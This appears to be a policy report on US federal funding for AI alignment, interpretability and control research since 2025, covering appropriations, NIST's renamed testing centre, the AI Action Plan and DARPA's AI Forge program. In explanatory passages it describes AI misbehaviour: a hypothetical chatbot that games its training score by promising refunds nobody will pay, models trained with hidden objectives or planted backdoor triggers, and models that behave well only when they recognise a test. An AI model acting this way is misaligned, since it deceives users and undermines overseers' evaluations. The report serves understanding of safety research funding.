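# US Federal Research Funding for AI Alignment and Interpretability Since 2025

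## How federal research money moves and what changed in 2025

The United States government is one of the world's largest funders of artificial intelligence (AI) research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which makes grants mainly to universities, puts over $700 million a year into AI research, according to its web page *Super Intelligence*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities for risky projects with possible military uses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, tests AI systems and writes voluntary standards for them. The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, which house some of the country's largest supercomputers.

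Most of this money goes toward making AI more capable or applying it to other problems. A much smaller share goes to research on whether AI systems do what people intend and why they behave as they do. In 2025, President Donald Trump's administration changed how the government talks about that work. It removed "safety" from the name of the main federal AI testing unit and began to describe its interest in AI in terms of security, standards and competitiveness. Seven weeks later, in its AI Action Plan, it also recommended that agencies invest in research on interpretability, control and robustness. The recommendation did not guarantee that agencies would award grants, a distinction that matters for much of this report.

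### Alignment and its neighbors

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and to detect misalignment, which occurs when a system's learned goals or behavior differ from what its developers or operators intended. For example, a phone company might want a customer-service chatbot to solve problems, but score it in training by how many conversations end without a complaint. Customers also stop complaining when they are told a refund is coming, so the chatbot may learn to get a high score by promising refunds that nobody will pay, even though no one programmed it to lie.

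Interpretability means methods for explaining why a model behaves as it does, often by studying its internal workings. A researcher might record the chatbot's internal activity while it makes true and false promises and look for a pattern that distinguishes them. If there is one, the company can use it to catch false promises without waiting for customers to complain.

Federal documents use "AI control" to mean methods that keep a system within bounds set by its operators. For example, a phone company could cap the refunds its AI system issues at $50 and require a human to approve larger ones. Alignment researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for safeguards that would hold even if the model were actively trying to get around them. A federal "control" project may therefore have nothing to do with models that resist their operators.

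Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to work as intended while someone is attacking it. Here, a customer could attack the chatbot by typing instructions designed to trick it into giving away a phone. Robustness is different from alignment, because a chatbot could resist every such trick and still make false promises to honest customers. Defense documents also use the related term AI assurance, which covers the testing and evidence that a system is dependable enough for a given use.

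### Core, adjacent and broad research

Federal budgets do not separate research on AI misalignment from other AI research, so anyone who wants a total has to sort the projects by hand. Three classes are enough to do this.

Core research directly addresses misalignment. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, funded and ran an experiment of this type. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of the four other teams that tried to find the objective succeeded. A federal grant for the same experiment would count as core research.

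Most interpretability work is adjacent research, meaning that it serves the study of misalignment among other aims. For example, NSF funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, which gives researchers remote access to the internals of large models. One researcher may use it to look for signs of deception and another to study how a model handles grammar, so the facility's cost can't sensibly be split between the two uses.

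Broad research is general work on AI reliability or security. A 2019 DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, sought defenses against manipulated inputs, such as altered images that cause a vision system to misread a scene. The title can mislead anyone searching by keyword, because "deception" here means people deceiving an AI system rather than deception by the system.

Some projects are hard to classify. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI to look for ways to detect "Trojans", which are behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and that stay hidden until a particular trigger appears. TrojAI's stated purpose is security, which puts it in the broad category. But many alignment researchers also worry about models that behave well in testing and badly under some rare condition,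 whether or not an attacker planted the behavior. A good detector might help with both problems, so one could reasonably call TrojAI adjacent. The classification of large programs like this can change an estimate a great deal, so a range is better than a single figure.

Most federal AI research falls outside all three classes. For example, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) lists a "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization" among recent Department of Energy awards. This project uses AI as a tool for geology, and although the tool may need to be reliable, the award does not fund the study of reliability.

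### From budget request to signed grant

The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends. FY2026, when NSF might spend money on interpretability, began on October 1, 2025.

The dollar starts as part of a budget request, the president's proposal to Congress. The White House budget office, formally the Office of Management and Budget, assembles it from what the agencies ask for and what the president wants. It has no legal force, and Congress has recently treated the science portion as little more than an opening position. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, sets the requests beside what Congress provided:

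| Agency | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | about $4.0 billion |
| NIST | about $833 million | about $1.85 billion | about $800 million |

The president requested about 45% as much money for NSF in FY2026 as Congress ultimately provided. He made almost the same request for FY2027. A proposed cut therefore shows what the administration wants, but it is weak evidence of what will happen to next year's grants.

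An authorization is a law that sets up a program or permits spending on it without providing the money. An appropriation is a law that provides money an agency may spend. The two amounts can differ widely. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF in FY2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. A bill that only authorizes an AI safety program would not fund it, even if enacted.

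Congress appropriates money through 12 annual bills. NSF and NIST share one, DARPA's money is in the defense bill, and the energy and water bill covers the national laboratories. These bills mostly fund large accounts, such as all of NSF's research, rather than individual topics. Congressional committees add more detailed instructions in reports that accompany the bills. Agencies usually follow these instructions because the same committees will write next year's bill, but the reports, unlike the statute, are not legally binding.

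Once the president signs the bill, the budget office releases the money to the agency in portions, and the agency sends Congress a spending plan that divides each account among programs. Program staff then write a solicitation, a public call for proposals that describes the research they want. The solicitation is often the first document in the process to mention interpretability or misalignment by name. Congress sets NSF's budget, but agency staff largely decide how much of it goes to alignment research, under the White House's priorities.

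Researchers write proposals, and the agency chooses which to fund. NSF sends each proposal to outside scientists for review and tries to answer within six months. DARPA gives a single program manager more say in the choice, and that manager typically sets milestones and can stop paying a team that misses them. The government owes no money until the last step, the obligation, which is a binding commitment of appropriated money such as a signed grant or contract.

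An announced sum may overstate what the agency has committed. NSF funds some multi-year grants in full at the start and others in yearly installments that depend on future appropriations. A five-year, $5 million award paid in installments might appear as a $1 million obligation in its first year. Universities also take part of each grant for buildings and administration. At an overhead rate of 50 percent of direct costs, they take about a third of the grant, and the researcher can spend the rest on salaries and computing.

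### Where the dollar gets stuck

The most common cause of delay is Congress. When lawmakers miss the October 1 deadline, they usually pass a continuing resolution, a temporary extension under which agencies keep spending at about the previous year's rate but generally cannot start new programs. If lawmakers don't pass one, funding lapses and much of the government shuts down. NSF makes no new grants during a shutdown, and its review panels do not meet.

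FY2026 opened with a 43-day shutdown, followed by a temporary extension, and Congress did not finish funding the science agencies until late January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. If NSF had wanted to use that money for a new interpretability program, the first grants would go out in early 2027, assuming two or three months for the solicitation, another three for researchers to write proposals, and six for review. That is about 20 months after the president sent his request, enough time for frontier AI companies to release several generations of models.

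Agencies can also lose money that Congress has appropriated. NSF has two years to obligate most of its research money, and whatever it has not obligated by then expires. If the budget office releases the money slowly, or NSF has too few staff to run reviews, some of it can expire. A 1974 law also allows the president to ask Congress to cancel appropriated money, and to withhold that money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. In August 2025 Trump made such a request for $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money expired before the 45 days were up. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, considers this illegal. The same method could be used on research money.

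Agencies can also cancel grants after awarding them. In the spring of 2025, NSF ended more than a thousand. A count of federal alignment funding therefore has to record which stage each sum has reached, because a total that combines requested and obligated money is meaningless.

### FY2027 appropriations as of December 2026

As of December 8, 2026, Congress had not enacted full-year FY2027 appropriations for NSF, NIST, DARPA or the Department of Energy. All four were running on a temporary extension that expires on December 11. The Senate passed the extension on August 8, the House passed it 370 to 48 on September 1, and Trump then signed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

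Another extension is the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November that he heard no one talking about finishing the annual bills and that he expected an extension into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The House and Senate disagree about how to pass one. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a Senate plan to combine the extension with the annual defense policy bill, a farm bill and other unfinished business, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill.

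On December 8 the House Appropriations Committee released its version, which would keep agencies open through March 19, 2027 (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). The bill provides full-year money only for Congress's own operations and for military construction and veterans (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*), so none of the agencies that matter for alignment research would get a full-year budget from it. If no bill becomes law by the end of December 11, funding will lapse for the third time in 2026.

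During the extension, NSF and NIST spend at close to the FY2026 rate, which is more than twice what the president requested for FY2027. But a new program in alignment or interpretability generally has to wait for a full-year bill, which under the House proposal would mean waiting until nearly halfway through the fiscal year.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NIST's AI testing unit has had three names in three years. President Joe Biden's administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its job was to develop the science of AI safety by testing advanced models for dangers to the public and to national security, and by publishing guidance on reducing those dangers. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but initially left the institute in place.

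On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said the center would support American innovation while checking that commercial AI met national security standards. He made it the AI industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. He also directed it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and covert influence, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

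The center could still study misalignment under its new name. Testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks requires many of the same methods as testing whether it deceives its operators, and a model that escapes its operators' control is a security problem on any definition. But the new mission did not name misalignment as a subject in its own right, and staff who wanted to study it now had to justify the work as security or measurement. How much they could do also depended on the center's budget and leadership, both of which proved unstable.

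The center was renamed again in autumn 2026, to CAISSI, for reasons unrelated to safety. The change followed Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026, and which was published as The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal usage. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump had tried out the phrase in a speech to the United Nations about a week before signing the order. He then held a poll on his social media account, where 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

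The order applies to letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other papers that are not statutes. It does not change the legal definition, so "super intelligence" covers whatever the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence, including ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations. A federal grant for "super intelligence research" may well concern crop forecasting. AI researchers normally write "superintelligence" as one word and use it for a hypothetical intellect far beyond human ability.

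On October 4, five days after the order, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the administration's AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), his co-leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose office oversees DARPA. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

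The announcement followed a White House meeting at which technology executives signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls for advanced AI. The Force's announced job is to coordinate policy and consult outside groups, not to fund research. The Justice Department also has a Super Intelligence Task Force, which issues guidance on corporate compliance. Giella's article seems to treat the two bodies as one.

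### Searching the records after the order

The change of vocabulary makes federal spending harder to trace. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc, so a grant from 2025 keeps its old wording while a new one on the same subject may use the new term. Laws keep "artificial intelligence" unless Congress amends them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has predicted that Congress will keep using the old term for most AI. Congress may therefore appropriate money for "artificial intelligence", and an agency may use it to solicit proposals on "super intelligence" and award a grant whose title uses neither term.

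Agencies have also moved at different speeds. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents and meeting recordings to describe how NASA's leaders pushed staff to speed up changes to the agency's communications and digital systems. The Department of Energy and NIST use both "super intelligence" and "AI". The Department of Energy announced awards in "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects Giella counted have "AI" in their names. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* dates from 2017 and got its current title nine years later, but it still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework".

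A search of federal records from late 2026 onward therefore has to use both terms, as well as "superintelligence" as one word. At NIST, "SI" has long meant the International System of Units, the modern metric system, so a search for that abbreviation will also return many documents about units of measurement. A search for the testing center has to include AI Safety Institute, CAISI, CAISSI and the early abbreviation AISI, which the UK's AI Security Institute also uses. The change in terms is incomplete even at NSF, where the website link labeled "Find funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence".

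## What the 2025 AI Action Plan asked agencies to fund

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Michael Kratsios directs, led the drafting and oversees how agencies carry it out. The plan has 30 sections, on subjects from data center permits to chip exports. The section closest to alignment research, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", consists of one paragraph of reasoning and three recommendations.

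The AI Action Plan argues that people understand little about the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems. Developers know in general how a language model works, but they often can't explain why it produced a particular output. That makes its behavior hard to predict, and an unpredictable system is hard to use in defense or other settings where lives are at stake. The White House concluded that breakthroughs on these problems would let the United States make fuller use of AI in national security.

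Most alignment researchers would accept these premises but worry more that developers who can't explain a model's outputs may also fail to notice that it has learned the wrong goal, which is a problem whether or not the military ever uses it. The section does not mention misalignment. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House used "alignment" in a different sense when it recommended that CAISI evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

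The White House's reasoning affects which projects fit. Suppose a model labels a truck as a missile launcher, and a researcher builds a tool that shows an analyst which parts of the image led to the mistake. That project fits well, even though it doesn't study the model's goals. A project on whether models conceal their goals could also fit, but the researcher would have to explain why it matters for national security.

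### The three recommendations

The most concrete recommendation was for DARPA to lead a technology development program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF. The recommended program became AI Forge, and DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) quotes the recommendation as the program's origin.

The White House also wanted the three subjects to be a priority in a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which OSTP would write. The plan would cover many agencies over several years, so it could influence more money than any single program. In April 2025, OSTP had already asked the public how to rewrite the Biden administration's version, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). The Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank,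 wanted the new strategy to favor work that companies have little commercial reason to do or publish, including ambitious projects on robustness and interpretability (CNAS 2025).

But the Action Plan also directed OSTP to use the strategy to prioritize research that makes AI more capable, and it did not specify how to divide money between the two. The strategy was due to cover three to five years of federal research, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (June 2025), a web page from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research.

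The remaining recommendation was for hackathons, where outside experts try to break a system with its owner's permission and report what they find. The Defense Department, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners would recruit people from American universities to test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* compares the idea to "Hack the Pentagon", a competition begun in the last year of the Obama administration.

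Hackathons work well for finding security flaws because a participant can prove on the spot that an attack succeeds. They are less suited to testing transparency, since two teams might explain a model's refusal differently and the judges may have no way to tell which explanation is right.

There is no public sign that the agencies have held the joint hackathons. The closest event is the *"AI versus AI" Hackathon*, which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) scheduled for five days in April 2026. NOAA invited participants to improve the testing, security and efficiency of its AI models. The event involves only one agency and has little to do with alignment.

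Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill on December 3, 2025, that would create something similar with prizes. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to run competitions on interpretability and adversarial robustness, starting within 270 days of enactment. Congress.wiki's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025) shows no progress since the day the bill was introduced. The bill authorizes a total of $10 million for FY2026 through FY2030, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

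### The recommendations on evaluation

The next section of the plan covers evaluations, which it defines as the way the industry assesses AI systems' performance and reliability. The White House made five recommendations there:

- NIST, including CAISI, should publish guidelines that help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes.
- NIST, the Department of Energy, NSF and other science agencies should support the science of measuring AI models.
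- CAISI should bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned.
- The Department of Energy and NSF should invest in testbeds, where researchers can try out AI systems in secure, realistic settings.
- The Commerce Department should convene the NIST AI Consortium to develop new measurement techniques.

The plan's recommendation on measurement science matters most for alignment. Researchers need evaluations that can detect when a model behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. But an agency could follow the recommendation just as faithfully by measuring how accurately a model reads medical scans, so the money would support alignment research only if the agency chose to spend it that way.

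### Recommendations without money

The plan appropriated no money and set no funding amount or deadline for any of its interpretability recommendations. Breaking Defense noted on the day of the plan's release that it "only 'recommends' actions rather than directing them".

The day it released the plan, the White House also issued three executive orders on other parts of it, but none covered interpretability. They dealt with ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy, exports of American AI, and permits for data centers, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

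Agencies therefore had to find the money in their existing budgets, which the administration was asking Congress to cut. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan argued that the plan gave NSF sweeping mandates, including investment in interpretable AI, while the administration was "gutting" the agency. Until Congress rejected the proposed cut to NSF's budget, the agency could not know whether it would have the money for a new program.

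### How advocates of oversight received it

Groups that wanted more oversight of AI were mostly pleased with the section. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had sent the administration its own proposals. MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, counted interpretability and control research among those included in the plan. In a longer post, ARI described a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. That description overstates the section's importance, since it is one of 30 and gives no dollar figure.

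The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group, also welcomed the attention to interpretability, but it had previously asked the government to go further by favoring interpretable AI in its purchases, especially for high-stakes uses, and signing research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organizations. A purchasing preference could have encouraged companies to do this research even without new grants. The plan did recommend changing the purchasing rules for language models, but the change was meant to exclude ideological bias.

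Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* found the plan encouraging compared with what many had feared. But it noted that nobody knew how much the government would invest in interpretability and robustness, and that the promise might be "little more than lip service". One person it interviewed called the plan a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control, the risk that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, listed interpretability and model behavior among the areas where the plan left gaps and the federal government might need to do more.

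### What agencies did next

The first year's record gives the doubters some support. The House Science Committee's briefing paper for a hearing on January 14, 2026, summarizes the recommendation on interpretability, control and robustness. It lists no follow-up action or dollar amount for that recommendation, although it lists both for several others. The only step it lists for the national research strategy is the April 2025 request for public comment, which came before the plan. Kratsios, the only witness, told the hearing that the plan had three priorities, none of which was interpretability: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

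The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the broadest check on the plan, audited all 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54, and had nine in progress. Public information was not enough to verify the remaining 33. Agencies had done best where they could satisfy a recommendation by publishing a document, and worse where it depended on appropriations, as research funding does, or on several agencies working together, as the hackathons do.

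Evaluation has moved faster, partly because CAISI could do much of it with its own staff. By August 2026 it had published tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also published a preliminary assessment, with the UK's AI Security Institute, of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. According to NIST (2026), the center was still developing evaluation guidelines at the end of September. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes an interagency group for national security testing that began under Biden and had expanded by May 2026.

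The table covers the recommendations that bear on alignment, with two others for comparison in the last rows.

| Recommendation | Agencies named | Later action | Money attached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, CAISI, NSF | AI Forge workshop in January 2026; research agenda in June 2026 | No sum in the House paper | DARPA; House Science Committee |
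| Priority in the national AI research strategy | OSTP | Public comment in April and May 2025; no later step in the House paper of January 2026 | None identified | NITRD; House Science Committee |
| Hackathons | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF | No joint event identified; NOAA scheduled its own for April 2026 | None identified | NOAA |
| Evaluation guidelines for agencies | NIST, CAISI | In development in September 2026 | None identified | NIST |
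| Science of measuring AI | NIST, Energy, NSF | CAISI tests of Chinese models by August 2026 | None identified | Wilson Center |
| Twice-yearly evaluation meetings | CAISI | No meetings identified; related testing taskforce larger by May 2026 | None identified | NIST |
| NIST AI Consortium on measurement | Commerce | None identified | None identified | |
| AI testbeds | Energy, NSF | NSF testbeds in agriculture, transportation and other fields by August 2026 | No total given | Wilson Center |
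| Automated cloud laboratories | NSF, Energy, NIST | National network announced by August 2026 | $380 million from NSF, at least $20 million from philanthropy | Wilson Center |
| Support for open AI models | NSF and others | Open models for science, led by the Allen Institute for AI | $75 million from NSF, $77 million from Nvidia | House Science Committee |

Only the two comparison rows contain large sums. An agency can quickly expand a program it favors, as NSF did with the laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. In January 2026 the House committee described an NSF funding opportunity of up to $100 million, and by August NSF's share had reached $380 million. The open models may help interpretability researchers, who need access to a model's internals, but the award funds building models for science rather than explaining their behavior.

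### One year as a research priority

The White House can also influence research spending through an annual memo. OSTP and the White House budget office send it to agency heads, listing the kinds of research they should favor in their budget proposals. An agency that wants money for interpretability has a stronger case if the subject is on the list.

*Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), a memo dated September 23, 2025, two months after the Action Plan, named four areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research: "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems"; adversarial robustness, resilience and security; new AI architectures; and more efficient, higher-performing AI techniques. The memo also called for better methods of evaluating AI.

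Interpretability had therefore become a budget priority, but the memo set no funding amount for it. McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, noted that the memo would not directly influence federal spending. The president's FY2027 request also weakened that priority by proposing to cut NSF's budget by more than half. NSF would then have had to more than double interpretability's share of its budget to keep funding it at the same level.

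The next memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), dropped the subject. Released on July 21, 2026, it sets out priorities for FY2028. Its main AI priority is the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The memo mentions neither interpretability nor adversarial robustness, and "control" appears only in other senses, such as AI controlling laboratory experiments. Its long list of priorities in mathematics and computer science includes cryptography and uncertainty quantification but not research on how AI models work.

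Kratsios and Vought don't explain the omission. They write that the Genesis Mission avoids "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant", and an official could apply that reasoning to interpretability, since the large AI companies have teams working on it. But they also tell agencies to prioritize work that industry is unlikely to do on its own. An agency could defend funding interpretability on those grounds, though it would now have to make the argument itself instead of pointing to the list. DARPA made a similar case the month before, writing that the problems AI Forge would study "lack immediate commercial payoff" and that companies had left them underfunded.

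## AI Forge, the joint program on interpretability, control and robustness

AI Forge funds university teams for projects of up to a year on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA leads the program, NSF co-leads it, and the AI testing center at NIST works closely with both. The program is the most direct response to the Action Plan's section on interpretability, and its research agenda is more explicit than the plan about the risk that AI systems learn the wrong goals. The program held its first competition in 2026, but neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have announced any winners by early December.

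### From the workshop to the first competition

In January 2026, DARPA brought eight frontier AI companies together with chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's published account does not name the companies. The group had to agree on AI problems that matter for national security but that companies had not prioritized. DARPA also talked to people who wrote the Action Plan. Matthew Marge, who manages the program at DARPA, presented the result as a consensus between companies and government. In *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), he calls it an unclassified technical roadmap.

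DARPA published the roadmap on June 1, 2026, as a list of 15 research challenges. Erwin Gianchandani, who runs NSF's technology directorate, said in the agency's announcement that the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. He did not describe it as safety research, although several of the challenges would be familiar to alignment researchers.

On the same day, DARPA sent universities a request for information, which closed on June 22. It was a survey and offered no funding. DARPA asked what each university could do in the three research areas, what computers it had and how closely it worked with defense contractors. It also asked whether the university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being chosen, which suggests how fast DARPA hoped to move. Each university could send only one response, approved by a senior official. The University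 of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* shows that its research office collected material from across the campus for its response.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses. The program then moved to a members' forum under Riverside Research, a nonprofit that does research for the military and intelligence agencies. Riverside Research asked member universities for abstracts (short proposals). In August 2026, *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, listed 129 participating institutions and zero active projects. Its *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first competition as closed.

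The missing announcement could mean that Riverside Research is still negotiating with the winners, or that it has signed agreements without publicizing them. Federal spending records may not quickly show which is true. Riverside signs the subcontracts with universities, so the government's obligation would normally appear under Riverside's name, perhaps before anyone has chosen a university team. That obligation would also cover Riverside's management costs, so only part of it would pay for research.

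### How money is meant to reach a university team

GovSignals sets out the process, which has six main steps:

1. Riverside Research sends a call for abstracts to universities in the forum.
2. Each university submits one abstract of up to five pages on one of the challenges.
3. The AI Forge Governing Council, which DARPA leads and NSF co-leads, chooses the teams that will go on to a "Pitch Day".
4. Those teams present their projects, and the council picks the winners.
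5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
6. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

In his slides, Marge promises "6-month venture cycles", which seems to conflict with a 12-month award. He probably meant the gap between competitions, since GovSignals expects a new call about every six months.

The limit of one abstract per university could greatly affect alignment research, because the council never sees the proposals a university doesn't select. A large university may have dozens of AI labs, and an alignment researcher has to compete with colleagues in computer security and robotics for a single place. A university strong in both alignment and security might well choose the security project, because the program is about national security and the university's defense contacts are probably in that field.

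Nonprofits and AI companies, which do much of today's alignment research, cannot apply on their own. They can join a university's team if Riverside Research and the government approve. National laboratories cannot take part. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project. Researchers on temporary visas can fill other roles if they get approval before the pitch stage.

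Universities also have to share what they produce. DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), told those unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. GovSignals says teams should release their work under a permissive open-source license, which lets anyone reuse it, including the AI companies.

### Who sets the priorities

DARPA and NSF make the final decisions through the council, but two advisory groups influence what it considers. One is a scientific advisory board made up of frontier AI companies. Marge's diagram of the program links these companies to the choice of challenges and projects. In return, they get early software releases, shared intellectual property, a pool of potential recruits and help with security clearances for their facilities. The other, a national security advisory board, contributes military and intelligence problems for the teams to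 work on.

Under this arrangement, the companies can stop a university from spending a year on a problem they have already solved. But they also have a stake in the outcome, and a company might prefer a project that makes its agents easier to sell to the Defense Department over one that could show its models deceiving their users. There is no public evidence that a company has steered the program this way, and the council could overrule one that tried. The risk is still greater for alignment than for robustness, because a project on misalignment is more likely to produce bad news about a particular company's model.

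DARPA also plans to revise the list of challenges every six months, which is unusual for a federal program. A fixed five-year agenda written in 2021 would have missed most of the problems that came with AI agents. But a doctoral thesis takes several years, and with such frequent revisions, a topic funded in the first year may be off the list by the third.

### Award sizes, computing and the missing total

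The official request lists awards of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" per project, with projects lasting up to one year and "several" awards per year. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), published on a grant-advice site, gives the same range without "or higher."

The first competition offered less money, with a cap of $1.5 million per project, including the university's overhead, according to GovSignals. At 50% overhead, a team that won the maximum would have about $1 million to spend. That might pay for part of a professor's time, three postdoctoral researchers and half a dozen graduate students for a year.

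In the first cycle, teams also get cloud computing and model credits (prepaid use of a company's models), neither of which counts toward the $1.5 million. There is no fixed limit per project, but each team has to estimate what it needs and justify the amount. For some projects this could be worth more than the cash, because universities can rarely afford to run thousands of long tests on the most advanced models. A professor with a normal grant might use up a year's computing budget on them in a week.

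Credits are less useful for interpretability. They normally let a researcher send a model prompts and read its answers, but not see or change what happens inside it. A team studying the internals of a frontier model would need special permission from the company. Otherwise it would have to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and examine, and hope that the findings also apply to the more capable closed models. Marge's slides and GovSignals' published answers mention credits but not access to internals.

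Neither DARPA's launch documents nor the official request gives a total budget for the program, and Griffin noted in June that nobody had disclosed one. NSF requests $655 million for AI in the overview of its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), which names several programs that would share the money but does not mention AI Forge. NSF sent that budget request to Congress two months before the program launched, which may be the only reason for the omission.

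The program's managers expect "several" awards per year. If that means five to ten, the projects would cost at most $7.5 million to $15 million per year under the first-cycle cap, plus computing and management. Griffin guessed that the program might support 20 to 60 projects at a time, which would cost up to $90 million, but that seems high given the managers' expectation. Even $90 million is less than a quarter of the $380 million that NSF put into remotely operated laboratories.

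### What the challenges ask for

DARPA divides the 15 challenges equally among the three areas. The interpretability challenges are mostly about turning laboratory methods into tools that a military operator could rely on.

Many current interpretability methods find only correlations. For example, a pattern inside a chatbot that accompanies its false promises could be a side effect. If the false promises stop when a researcher suppresses the pattern, that is much better evidence that the pattern helps cause them. DARPA wants such causal methods to work on large models, and to predict how a model will behave under stress as well as explain what it has already done.

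Another challenge is to explain failures that develop over many steps, without looking inside the model. Suppose an AI agent orders spare parts for an air base. On Monday it misreads a delivery date, and by Friday it has ordered 10,000 unneeded tires. Investigators may have to trace the error back to Monday using only a log of the agent's actions.

DARPA also wants AI systems that can explain other AI systems, because there are too few experts to do it by hand. An automated explanation may be fluent but wrong, leading people to trust the model more when they should trust it less. A related challenge covers agents, which set goals, make plans, use tools and store memories. Researchers would try to reconstruct why an agent took a whole series of actions. The remaining interpretability challenge is to check scientific results from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds the reviewers'. This fits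 the heading loosely, but alignment researchers have long worked on the same problem as "scalable oversight".

The control challenges come closest to what most researchers would call alignment. DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent". In the steerability challenge, teams would try to build models that follow their operators' intent, recognize when they are unsure and ask for help when the stakes are high.

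DARPA gives two reasons why models fail to follow intent. One is goal misspecification, where developers reward the wrong thing, as the phone company did when it scored its chatbot by complaints. The other is "goal misgeneralization", which DARPA defines as a skill that works in training and then fails badly in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually use that term instead for cases where the skill carries over to the new situation but the intended goal does not.

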